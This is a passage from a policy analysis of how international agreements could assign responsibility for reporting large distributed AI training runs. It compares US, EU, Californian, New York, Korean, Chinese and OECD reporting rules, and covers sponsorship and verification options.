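| Test | Firm X as it is | The whole firm, including the parent, in D |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the researchers | Every member state with a citizen on the team | The same |
| Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | A and B | None |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent only | A | None |
| Ownership of at least 50% | A, unless someone elsewhere owns half of the parent | None, unless someone in a member state owns half of the parent |
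| Origin of the chips | The exporting state, if it is a member | The same |

The last row covers a case the tax rule could not, in which the whole firm is in D. D's data centres still need chips, and the exporting state could refuse to supply more unless the operators reported Firm X's run. Counting linked sites together would also help with the original version of Firm X, much as the 2025 draft treaty's definition of a chip cluster would.

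But exporting states should come last in the ranking. They know less about the run than A, B or C, and the United States would answer for much of the world's training, because American companies design most of the advanced chips. The condition also weakens once the chips have arrived, because an exporter can then refuse only new chips and perhaps repairs, and a developer that already has enough computers for its run can do without those for a while. D might also buy from China, whose chips are less powerful but come without American conditions.

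## AI laws that already require developers to report

Most AI laws now in force apply to any developer that offers a model in the territory, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model, so legislators have rarely had to decide a developer's nationality. These laws depend on developers wanting customers in the territory, which even a state that exports no chips may have. Their thresholds mostly cover all the computing behind a model, which avoids the gap that a separate threshold for each site creates. But developers mostly have to report on released models, risks and accidents. Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's requires a notice because of the size of a training run. An American proposal would have required one too, but it never took effect.

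### The American proposal of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

A "covered U.S. person" would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. So would anyone who acquired, developed or came to possess a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Notices would have been due every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and would have had to include activities planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results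 of safety tests, which the firm would have had 30 days to answer. A firm that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

Six months is generous notice, but the fixed filing dates would have let some runs finish before they were reported. A developer that decided on a run on 16 April and finished it in June would not have had to report it until 15 July. Requiring developers to file before each run would have prevented this with little extra work, since the bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The penalties were small for firms of this size. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) mentions a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

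The definition of a covered U.S. person included companies organised under American law, "including foreign branches". It also took in American citizens, permanent residents and any individual in the United States. It didn't mention foreign subsidiaries, and the law firm Steptoe took this to mean that the rule would not cover them. Steptoe also counted companies located in the United States as covered, but the proposed text extended that part of the definition only to individuals. A company incorporated abroad with an office in San Francisco might therefore have had no duty, while each of its employees there was a covered person. (So was an American engineer working in London. The bureau can hardly have wanted employees to file in person, but the text didn't rule it out.)

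If state A is the United States, Firm X's parent is a covered U.S. person. But the subsidiary in B conducts the run, so probably no company has to report it. If Firm X turned the subsidiary into a branch, the parent would have to report all 3×10²⁶ FLOP, including the computing in C and D.

If the parent owned the computers, it might have had to report them in either case, because the cluster rule applied regardless of location. But the sites in C and D would probably have counted as separate clusters. The rule treated machines as one cluster only if the network between them carried more than 300 gigabits per second, and the links in Google's test across four American regions carried 2 to 5.

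The executive order was in effect only until January 2025 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*), when President Trump revoked it before the bureau had issued a final rule. The entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, lists the proposal as not finalised, but it relies on a copy from November 2024. The bureau doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but no mandatory federal system has replaced it. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the federal government does not regulate the development of frontier AI models. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for early government access to them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS.

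### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, even for free.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a tenth of the threshold in the American proposal, and the EU can also designate smaller models, according to CSIS. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of knowing that it will. The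 threshold covers all the computing used to train the model, so it doesn't matter that Firm X's computers are in two countries.

Firm X's run is 30 times the EU threshold, and the firm would know this as soon as it approved the plan. The notice could therefore be due well before the run starts. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run. But the firm has two weeks to file, and a campus the size of the one in Johor could finish the run in nine days. If Firm X approved a run there and started it the same day, it could file on time after the run had finished.

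A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The Act exempts some open-source models, but not those with systemic risk. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the authorities. If it believes that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

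Suppose B is an EU member. If Firm X's subsidiary sells the model under its own name, the subsidiary is the provider and needs no representative. If the American parent sells it, the parent is the provider because it had the model developed, and it could appoint the subsidiary as its representative. Either way, the notice goes to the Commission, so the dispute between A and B over the subsidiary's nationality hardly matters.

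A representative would also help with a problem in the parent-first tax model, where C may have no local company to ask for a declaration. An agreement could require any foreign firm that uses a very large amount of computing in C to appoint a representative there before the training run. The EU requires the appointment only before the model goes on the market, when training is normally over.

The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as recruitment software. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can fine their providers from August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

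Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. It is too early to judge how well enforcement works, but providers already seem unsure what they must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI didn't report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and it hasn't disclosed whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of a government health website in Australia. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. A FLOP threshold is less open to doubt than the definition of a serious incident.

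### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a "frontier developer" as a person that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner.

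A foreign parent's sales therefore count towards the revenue test, but the duties fall on the company that did the training, which for Firm X is the subsidiary in B. The parent might also have these duties if ordering the run amounts to starting the training. Because of the revenue test, the stricter rules for large developers don't cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing.

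SB 53 doesn't require developers to give notice before they start training a model. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, and it normally has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, according to Rahman.

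New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies many of California's definitions but is stricter in places. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and they can change the quarterly schedule only if the state agrees.

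New York also requires a large developer to file a statement of who it is and, if it is privately held, who owns it before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed and can fine those that fail to file $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The fine comes to only $365,000 a year, so the public list may put more pressure on a large developer than the fine does. An AI agreement could use a similar statement to identify a firm's ultimate parent before the firm's first large training run.

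According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", so one office of engineers in Manhattan could be enough for the law to apply. California's definitions have no territorial limit, although the US Constitution restricts how far a state can regulate business that has no connection with it.

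Both laws count affiliates' revenue together, but neither expressly does the same for their computing. Suppose one subsidiary of Firm X trained a model with 0.9×10²⁶ operations and another continued the training with the same amount. The finished model would be well above the 10²⁶ threshold, but each subsidiary could argue that it had used less than that itself. This argument is harder to make in New York, whose definition of a "person" includes a group of persons "acting in concert". California's definitions have no such wording.

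Illinois passed a third state law in July 2026, which requires independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Federal legislation could still replace all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined an override with a federal power to block unsafe models. Congress has passed neither draft. California is still working out how to apply its own law, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect early choices, including which companies it should cover, to shape the state's policy for years.

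### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. For AI systems above a training compute threshold, companies must identify and reduce risks, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The submission covers how the company manages those risks and is not advance notice of a training run.

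A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it had at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in total revenue the year before, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the safety results, and the Act treats the representative's violations as the company's own. The EU requires a representative regardless of the provider's size, so a small foreign laboratory with a very large model could need one in Europe but not in Korea. Korea's fines are low, at up to 30 million won for failing to appoint a representative, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

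China's 2023 rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a condition that officials interpret broadly. In practice, providers do this before launch. The rules have no FLOP threshold, so a small chatbot may need a filing, while a huge model that is never offered to the Chinese public does not.

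The filing rules would treat ByteDance's possible training in Johor differently from the connecting factors considered so far. The company would have to file if it offered the model to the public in China, regardless of the location of the computers or its Cayman Islands parent. If it offered the model only in other countries, it wouldn't have to file, even though its head office is in Beijing. The regulator can have a foreign developer's service blocked inside China if it breaks the rules, but this gives the regulator little power over training elsewhere. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI, but no duty to give notice of training runs.

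### How common these duties are

Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for rules on general-purpose AI up to 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. They left out the United States and China because they were studying places without a frontier developer, each of which has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

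Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required model developers to have their models evaluated. (Korea's duty is to assess risk, which the survey treats as a separate area from evaluation.) Binding duties mostly fall on the businesses that use or sell AI systems. Schwab and colleagues did not count notices of training runs separately, but such notices are probably very rare outside the EU, since so few of the rules bind model developers at all.

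A state like C would therefore probably need a new law to carry out its part of an agreement, and it might also need a new authority. About four in five public bodies in the survey had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost none of those that evaluate models could act on what they found.

### Market access as a connecting factor

A state that controls access to its market can obtain information from a developer that has no staff, computers or parent company there. Most of the other rules fail in this case. Suppose all of Firm X, including its parent, is in D. If the firm wants to sell its model in B, B can refuse until the firm files a declaration, whatever D's position on the agreement. Chip exporters have a similar power, but it weakens once the chips have arrived, whereas B can stop further sales for as long as the firm wants customers there.

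Market access, however, would be a poor way to choose the one state that declares a run. A successful model is on sale in most of the world, so every party could demand a declaration of the same run. Three reports from A, B and C already caused trouble for the registry, and this rule could produce a hundred. The rule also depends on where the firm will sell the model, which it may not have decided when training starts. A firm that hasn't decided whether to sell in the EU could argue that it is not yet a provider there and so has nothing to notify.

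When a developer files a report in one market, regulators in other markets don't automatically receive it. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that developers can easily comply with different rules in different places, because only the documents change and the model stays the same. A firm could give full documentation to European customers and much less to everyone else. Other scholars reply that the EU's code of practice includes safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country. That may be right about safety measures, but a declaration is a document, so a developer could still file it in only one place. An agreement would have to require the state that receives the declaration to share it with the other parties.

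### Who would report Firm X's run

The table covers a case in which A is the United States, B is an EU member and the parent's office is in California. The group has revenue above $500 million and sells the model in each market listed. These are national or EU laws, so D's attitude to the agreement doesn't affect them.

| Law | Who must report | What they report, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 US proposal (never in force) | Probably no company; the parent if it used a branch in B | The run, every quarter, looking six months ahead |
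| EU AI Act | Whichever company sells the model under its own name | The model, within two weeks of knowing that it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP; serious incidents without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | The subsidiary, and perhaps the parent | A public report at release; risks from internal use every three months; incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The developer's identity before it works or sells in the state; then much the same as California, but incidents within 72 hours |
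| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The company serving Korean users, through a representative if it has no office there | How it manages the model's risks, if the system meets the other conditions |
| China's filing rules | The company offering the service to the public | The service and its security assessment, in practice before launch |

Firm X would have to deal with five authorities under the laws in the lower five rows. The European Commission is the only one that would receive a notice triggered by the run's size, and that notice doesn't have to include the data centres' addresses. C would receive nothing from Firm X under any of these laws, although 60% of the computing takes place there.

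To check the notice, a government would need a separate list of data centres. Rahman recommends combining rules on models with registration of large clusters, to make distributed training harder to hide. The American proposal of 2024 included both, although its definition of a cluster would have counted the sites in C and D as separate clusters.

### Models that a firm uses only internally

A developer can benefit from a model without selling it, for example by using it to write its own software or to help train the next model. Suppose Firm X finishes its training run and gives the model only to its own researchers.

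The EU Act would probably not apply. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. It is unclear whether Firm X would be excluded if it used the model to write software that it then sold, because the model might be essential to that product. The firm would judge this first, and the Commission might not know there was anything to question. China's rules exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, and the Korean Act would apply only if there were some effect on Korea's market or users.

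California's and New York's laws work better here, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, even if it never releases it. Large developers must have procedures for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and the summaries they send every three months are about models used internally. But the summaries don't have to state how much computing a run used, when it took place or where the machines are. New York's law also applies only if the model is at least partly developed or used in the state. Firm X's researchers are in B, so New York might never learn of the model.

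The 2024 proposal dealt with internal models most simply. It would have required a company conducting a large training run to give notice, regardless of what it later did with the model. If the proposal's definition of a covered person had also included "foreign subsidiaries," it would have covered Firm X's run.

Parties to an agreement could still use market access to learn about internal models. B could let Firm X sell an older model only if the whole group declared all its large runs, including those for models it never intended to release. Most leading developers sell products in many countries and would find it hard to refuse. The condition would not affect a laboratory that sold nothing. If that laboratory's parent, staff and computers were all in D, only the states that supplied its chips would have a way to get a declaration.

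## What changes when firms report directly to an international body

Under most national laws and treaties, a government collects a developer's declaration or passes it on. An agreement could instead have Firm X report directly to an international body. Companies already do something similar when they send voluntary AI safety reports to the OECD and compulsory notices to the European Commission. Direct reporting would make Firm X's computing much easier to add up, because one report can cover the computers in both C and D. The agreement would still need an answering state, because an international body has no police and can't enter a data centre unless the government there allows it.

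### The OECD's register of company reports

The Hiroshima code is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, which the G7 countries endorsed in 2023. Organisations report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Reporting began in February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* records that 19 of them arrived by the end of April, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

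The second round followed a revised questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) launched in May with a particular focus on small and medium-sized businesses. The OECD register had 35 new reports by the end of November 2026:

| Country given for the filer | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
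| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 4 | 3 |

No Chinese organisation filed in either year. The filers include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, and only a few train very large models. At least nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had not filed again by the end of November 2026.

The register lists each filer's name and country but not which companies in its group the report covers. Firms have handled this in different ways. The parent company of the Japanese telecoms group NTT filed for the whole group. NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a group-wide risk policy, within which each service company writes its own rules.

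The Canadian telecoms company TELUS and its technology division, TELUS Digital, filed separately in 2025. TELUS's report (2025) refers to an AI policy for the whole organisation, while TELUS Digital's (2025) describes the division's own list of AI tools and incident procedure. In 2026 only TELUS filed. TELUS Digital was still operating that May, when it announced an expansion in Asia (TELUS Digital, 2026), but the register doesn't show whether its parent now reports for it.

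OpenAI filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) as "OpenAI" and filed in 2026 as OpenAI Opco, LLC, one of the group's operating companies. OpenAI Group PBC published OpenAI's policy paper in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). Anthropic filed in 2026 as Anthropic PBC, its parent company. So the signer has been a parent, an operating company, or both a parent and its division.

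The register lists Google's 2025 report under the United States. It has no British entry in either year, so any account of Google DeepMind's work in London is presumably in Google's report.

The questionnaire does little to make the reports consistent. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has no question about the filer's legal identity, the companies it reports for, individual training runs or the location of its computers. The new version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, includes a question about the filer's role, such as model developer.

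For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 filers, mostly those who had drafted the reports. Some had not known whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies. One company's report was about 10 pages long and another's about 60.

Even this voluntary system needs a rule about nationality. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a filer must be "based in" an eligible jurisdiction. Eligible filers come from OECD countries and related ones, according to the Mexican university UDLAP. OECD staff check where a filer is based but not whether its report is true. Before accepting a report from ByteDance, the OECD would have to decide whether the company was based in Beijing or the Cayman Islands.

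The heaviest penalty is removal from the list of participants, for example for filing an inaccurate report or going more than a year without filing a new one. By Brookings' count, 57 countries and one region support the process, but each participant alone is responsible for what it reports. The register is therefore good evidence that large developers will report to an international organisation, at least about their policies and when they can choose what to cover, but much weaker evidence that they would give accurate notice of every large training run.

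### The European Commission as the recipient

The EU's AI Office has much more power over the firms that report to it. Developers notify the Commission directly about large models, so neither their home governments nor EU member states have to pass the notices on.

The firm must still work out which of its companies is the provider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the group's largest models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. Its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The framework therefore describes the same safety procedures to two regulators, each of which can hold a different company responsible.

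That arrangement is fairly strong evidence that a multinational can give one account of its work to several authorities. It also shows that direct reporting still requires choosing a responsible company. An Irish company is a natural choice under a law about selling models in Europe, but it would be a strange choice for a notice about a training run it took no part in.

A new international body would also lack many of the Commission's powers. If a provider doesn't pay a fine, the Commission can collect the money through the courts of a member state. The AI Office can rely on 27 governments that have already agreed to enforce the Commission's decisions, and few other international organisations have similar support.

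### What the current proposals leave open

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to propose ways for states to check declarations about computing jobs that use thousands of AI chips for months. The paper uses "declared" to mean self-reported, so the declarations would presumably come from the organisations that own or use large clusters. A cluster's owner and user can be different companies, as Amazon and Anthropic are at New Carlisle. Self-reporting doesn't settle which of them should file, or which state is responsible if neither does.

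The proposal is more helpful on what happens after somebody has filed. States would check that each declared use was as described. They would also check that the known data centres had accounted for all their computing, and that nobody had hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of evidence, each of which could eventually be enough by itself:

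- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

For Firm X, the devices and sensors would have to be at the data centres in C and D, but most of the people to interview are in B. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade the three technical layers until much more research is done, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation. An international body could therefore begin in B, even though B has none of the computers. It would need B's permission to hold interviews and B's laws to protect anyone who came forward.

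The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026) asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. It doesn't specify who would tell the institution that a model had crossed one. It asks companies for safety protocols and independent testing, and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents, so either companies or governments could end up reporting to the institution.

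The 21 September copy of the call lists the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China is on it. Others could still join, which may be why Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, counts Finland, Norway and 20 other countries two weeks later. Uuk reports that the Commission's technology chief has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

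The Paris Declaration of November is closer to the existing system. According to the text from Government.nl, "competent national authorities" would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance. States A, B and C could each claim to be competent for Firm X, or each claim that another was. The signatories want companies and governments to share information about serious incidents, but they have agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

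### Why one report to one body would help

No international body yet receives compulsory notices of training runs, so the case for direct reporting rests mostly on argument rather than experience. One argument is that the body could compare a run's total compute with the threshold. Firm X would report all 3×10²⁶ FLOP, so State C wouldn't have to decide whether its own share was large enough to matter, and nobody would have to reconcile three national declarations of the same run.

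A and B also wouldn't need to agree on the subsidiary's nationality before anyone filed. Even if they argued for months, as governments did in the pipeline dispute, the body would already have the figures. The declaration would arrive sooner too, because no national authority would have to pass it on.

D's refusal to join the agreement would matter less at this stage. The researchers in B launched the run, so their records should show how much of it takes place in D. The firm can report that without help from D's government.

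The NTT and OpenAI documents are some evidence that one filing can cover a whole group. But a head office can write a policy document largely by itself, whereas a declaration needs accurate figures from several companies and data centres. Several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that coordinating their own departments had been a significant challenge even for the OECD questionnaire.

Direct reporting would also put every developer's plans in one place. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and centralise power, and B might cite such risks to forbid the subsidiary from filing. Limiting the declaration to dates, totals, places and company names, and keeping the training data and methods in B, could reduce the risks. The parties would still have to promise not to block the filing.

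### Choosing the company that files

If an agreement simply told "the developer" to file, Firm X's parent and subsidiary could each plausibly say the other was responsible, because the parent ordered the run and the subsidiary launched it. There is good evidence that this difficulty is real, since OpenAI alone has used two companies for two laws and a trading name for its first OECD report.

Which company signs the report arguably matters less when the report must cover the whole group. The agreement could let the group choose which company files and, as with the minimum tax return, hold all its companies in member states responsible until one has filed properly. This approach is still untested for training runs.

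The choice would matter more if the declaration were false. Firm X could pick a subsidiary with no money or staff, and fining that company would achieve very little. Requiring the ultimate parent to sign as well would help, as long as the parent was in a state that would enforce the fine. The group should also keep one permanent identification number, because a company's name could easily change during a training run that lasts several months. For example, the company that the OECD listed as NTT Corporation in April 2025 now appears in the register as NTT, Inc.

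### Fines and inspections still need a state

A legal duty on Firm X's subsidiary to declare its training runs would normally come from B's legislation, even if the subsidiary sent its declaration to the international body. If the subsidiary refused to declare, the body would have to ask B to fine it. If an inspector wanted to see the computers, the body would have to ask C or D for access.

Placing duties on data-centre operators is probably the best way to make firms report. As under the parent-first rule, C could forbid its operators to start a very large job without a registration number. The international body would issue the number only after Firm X had declared the whole run, including the part in D. Nobody would have to fine a foreign parent, because 60% of the planned computing couldn't start without the number.

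The operator in C would see only its own share of the run, so its duty would have to start well below the declaration threshold, perhaps at 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for the Johor campus, about 2,000 Nvidia H100s could do that much work in 90 days, so this limit would be near the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind. More customers would have to ask for a number, but most could just state that their whole run was below 2×10²⁶ FLOP.

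There is evidence for parts of this arrangement. Heim and colleagues think computing providers could probably recognise large training runs from information they already have, and the American rule of November 2026 makes operators investigate certain customers. No country yet requires operators to check for an international registration number. Firm X could also avoid the duty by moving all its computing to D, if D had enough chips.

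Inspections in D are harder, because duties on C's operators don't give inspectors access there. Baker and colleagues mention that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that a party refusing to cooperate is breaking the rules. An agreement could also make the refusal a breach. For Firm X, the body could record 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP as unverified and refuse to issue a number for the firm's next run until someone had confirmed the figure. But if Firm X were willing to admit inspectors and D forbade it, presuming guilt would be unfair to the firm, so D's refusal should probably count against the firm only if it could have trained the model elsewhere.

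If the body could stop a run by withholding a number, it would have considerable power over an important industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement when the same system is used for verification. This would protect Firm X from an arbitrary refusal, but a slow vote could give it a reason to start the run elsewhere.

### When each state waits for another

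Direct reporting could even make governments less careful. If B must declare Firm X's run and doesn't, it has broken the agreement, but if only the firm must file, a missing declaration might put no government in breach. If the body wrote to A, A would point out that the subsidiary launched the run in B, B would reply that the computers were in C and D, and C would say that its share was below the threshold.

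This argument is about incentives, but governments have behaved similarly before. During the Rhodesia sanctions, Switzerland, Britain and the United States each did not interfere with some companies' foreign operations.

The agreement could require every developer to have a sponsor, meaning a member state that has agreed in writing to take responsibility for it. The developer would still file its declaration directly with the international body, so the sponsor couldn't delay it. The sponsor would receive a copy, question the developer's staff if the figures looked wrong, and punish the developer for a false report. The body would not issue a registration number until a state had accepted these duties.

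Seabed mining shows that states will accept such a role, but also that companies can look for an undemanding sponsor. An AI agreement could accept as sponsor only a state where the firm's research team or training records are located, which for Firm X means B.

A state also has to agree to sponsor a firm, and a firm that wants to hide a run won't ask one to. The agreement would therefore need a fallback for developers without a sponsor. The parent-first rule could provide it by making A responsible for any run that Firm X had failed to register. A would have accepted this fallback when it joined the agreement, even if it had never agreed to sponsor the firm.

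### A parent outside the agreement

If Firm X's parent were in a state outside the agreement, it might have no duty to report to the international body. B could compel the subsidiary to report, but perhaps not to obtain figures that only the parent had. If the parent launched the run itself, using its own staff and computers in its home state, no member state could compel anyone in the group to report it. This is a realistic possibility for an agreement that the United States might not join.

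Direct reporting lets a company file even when its government won't take part. Three American companies signed the Paris Declaration without their government, which is some evidence that companies would use this option. But the declaration required much less than advance notice of every large run would. A company might stop filing if a competitor used the information, or if its home government told it to stop.

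If the parent company didn't want to file, member states would have to make access to their customers, data centres or chips conditional on filing. Each condition would again depend on a state being willing to enforce it.

### Firm X with and without a sponsor

In the first column of results, the agreement requires firms to file with an international body but doesn't assign any state to check or enforce the filing. In the second column, a sponsor is responsible for the firm, and operators in member states require a registration number for large jobs. State A is the fallback if it is a party to the agreement and the parent company is located there.

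| Situation | Direct reporting alone | With a sponsor and duties on operators |
|---|---|---|
| Firm X declares the whole run | The body has one total of 3×10²⁶ FLOP but may be unable to check it | B checks the researchers' records, and C checks its operator's |
| Firm X files nothing | The body may never hear of the run, and each state can wait for another | C's operator refuses the job; A must follow up if the firm has no sponsor |
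| Firm X reports only the computing in C | The reported total is below the threshold | B can find D's share in the researchers' records |
| The parent moves to D | The subsidiary can file, but no state must make it | B remains the sponsor |
| Everything except the parent moves to D | The parent can file if it chooses | A must obtain a declaration from the parent but can't check the computing |
| The whole firm moves to D | Any declaration is voluntary | The same, unless the firm needs customers or chips from a member state |

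Some evidence supports the outcomes predicted for direct reporting alone, because companies already choose what to report to the OECD register and the OECD doesn't check their answers. The outcomes predicted for reporting with a sponsor are supported only by argument. Seabed mining has sponsors, airlines have identifying codes and American export rules put duties on data-centre operators, but no regime has combined these measures for training runs.

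A sponsor would probably make the most difference in the third row. Firm X could file an accurate report on the computers in C, and an official who saw only that report would have no reason to ask about D. B could find the omission by reading the run's schedule or asking an engineer how many sites had worked on the run.

If the whole firm is in D, there may be no records or staff in a member state to examine. Of the six layers Baker and colleagues describe, intelligence work most clearly functions without D's cooperation. A former employee could also report the run after leaving the country. The international body might learn of the run either way, but no member state would gain the authority to make Firm X declare it.
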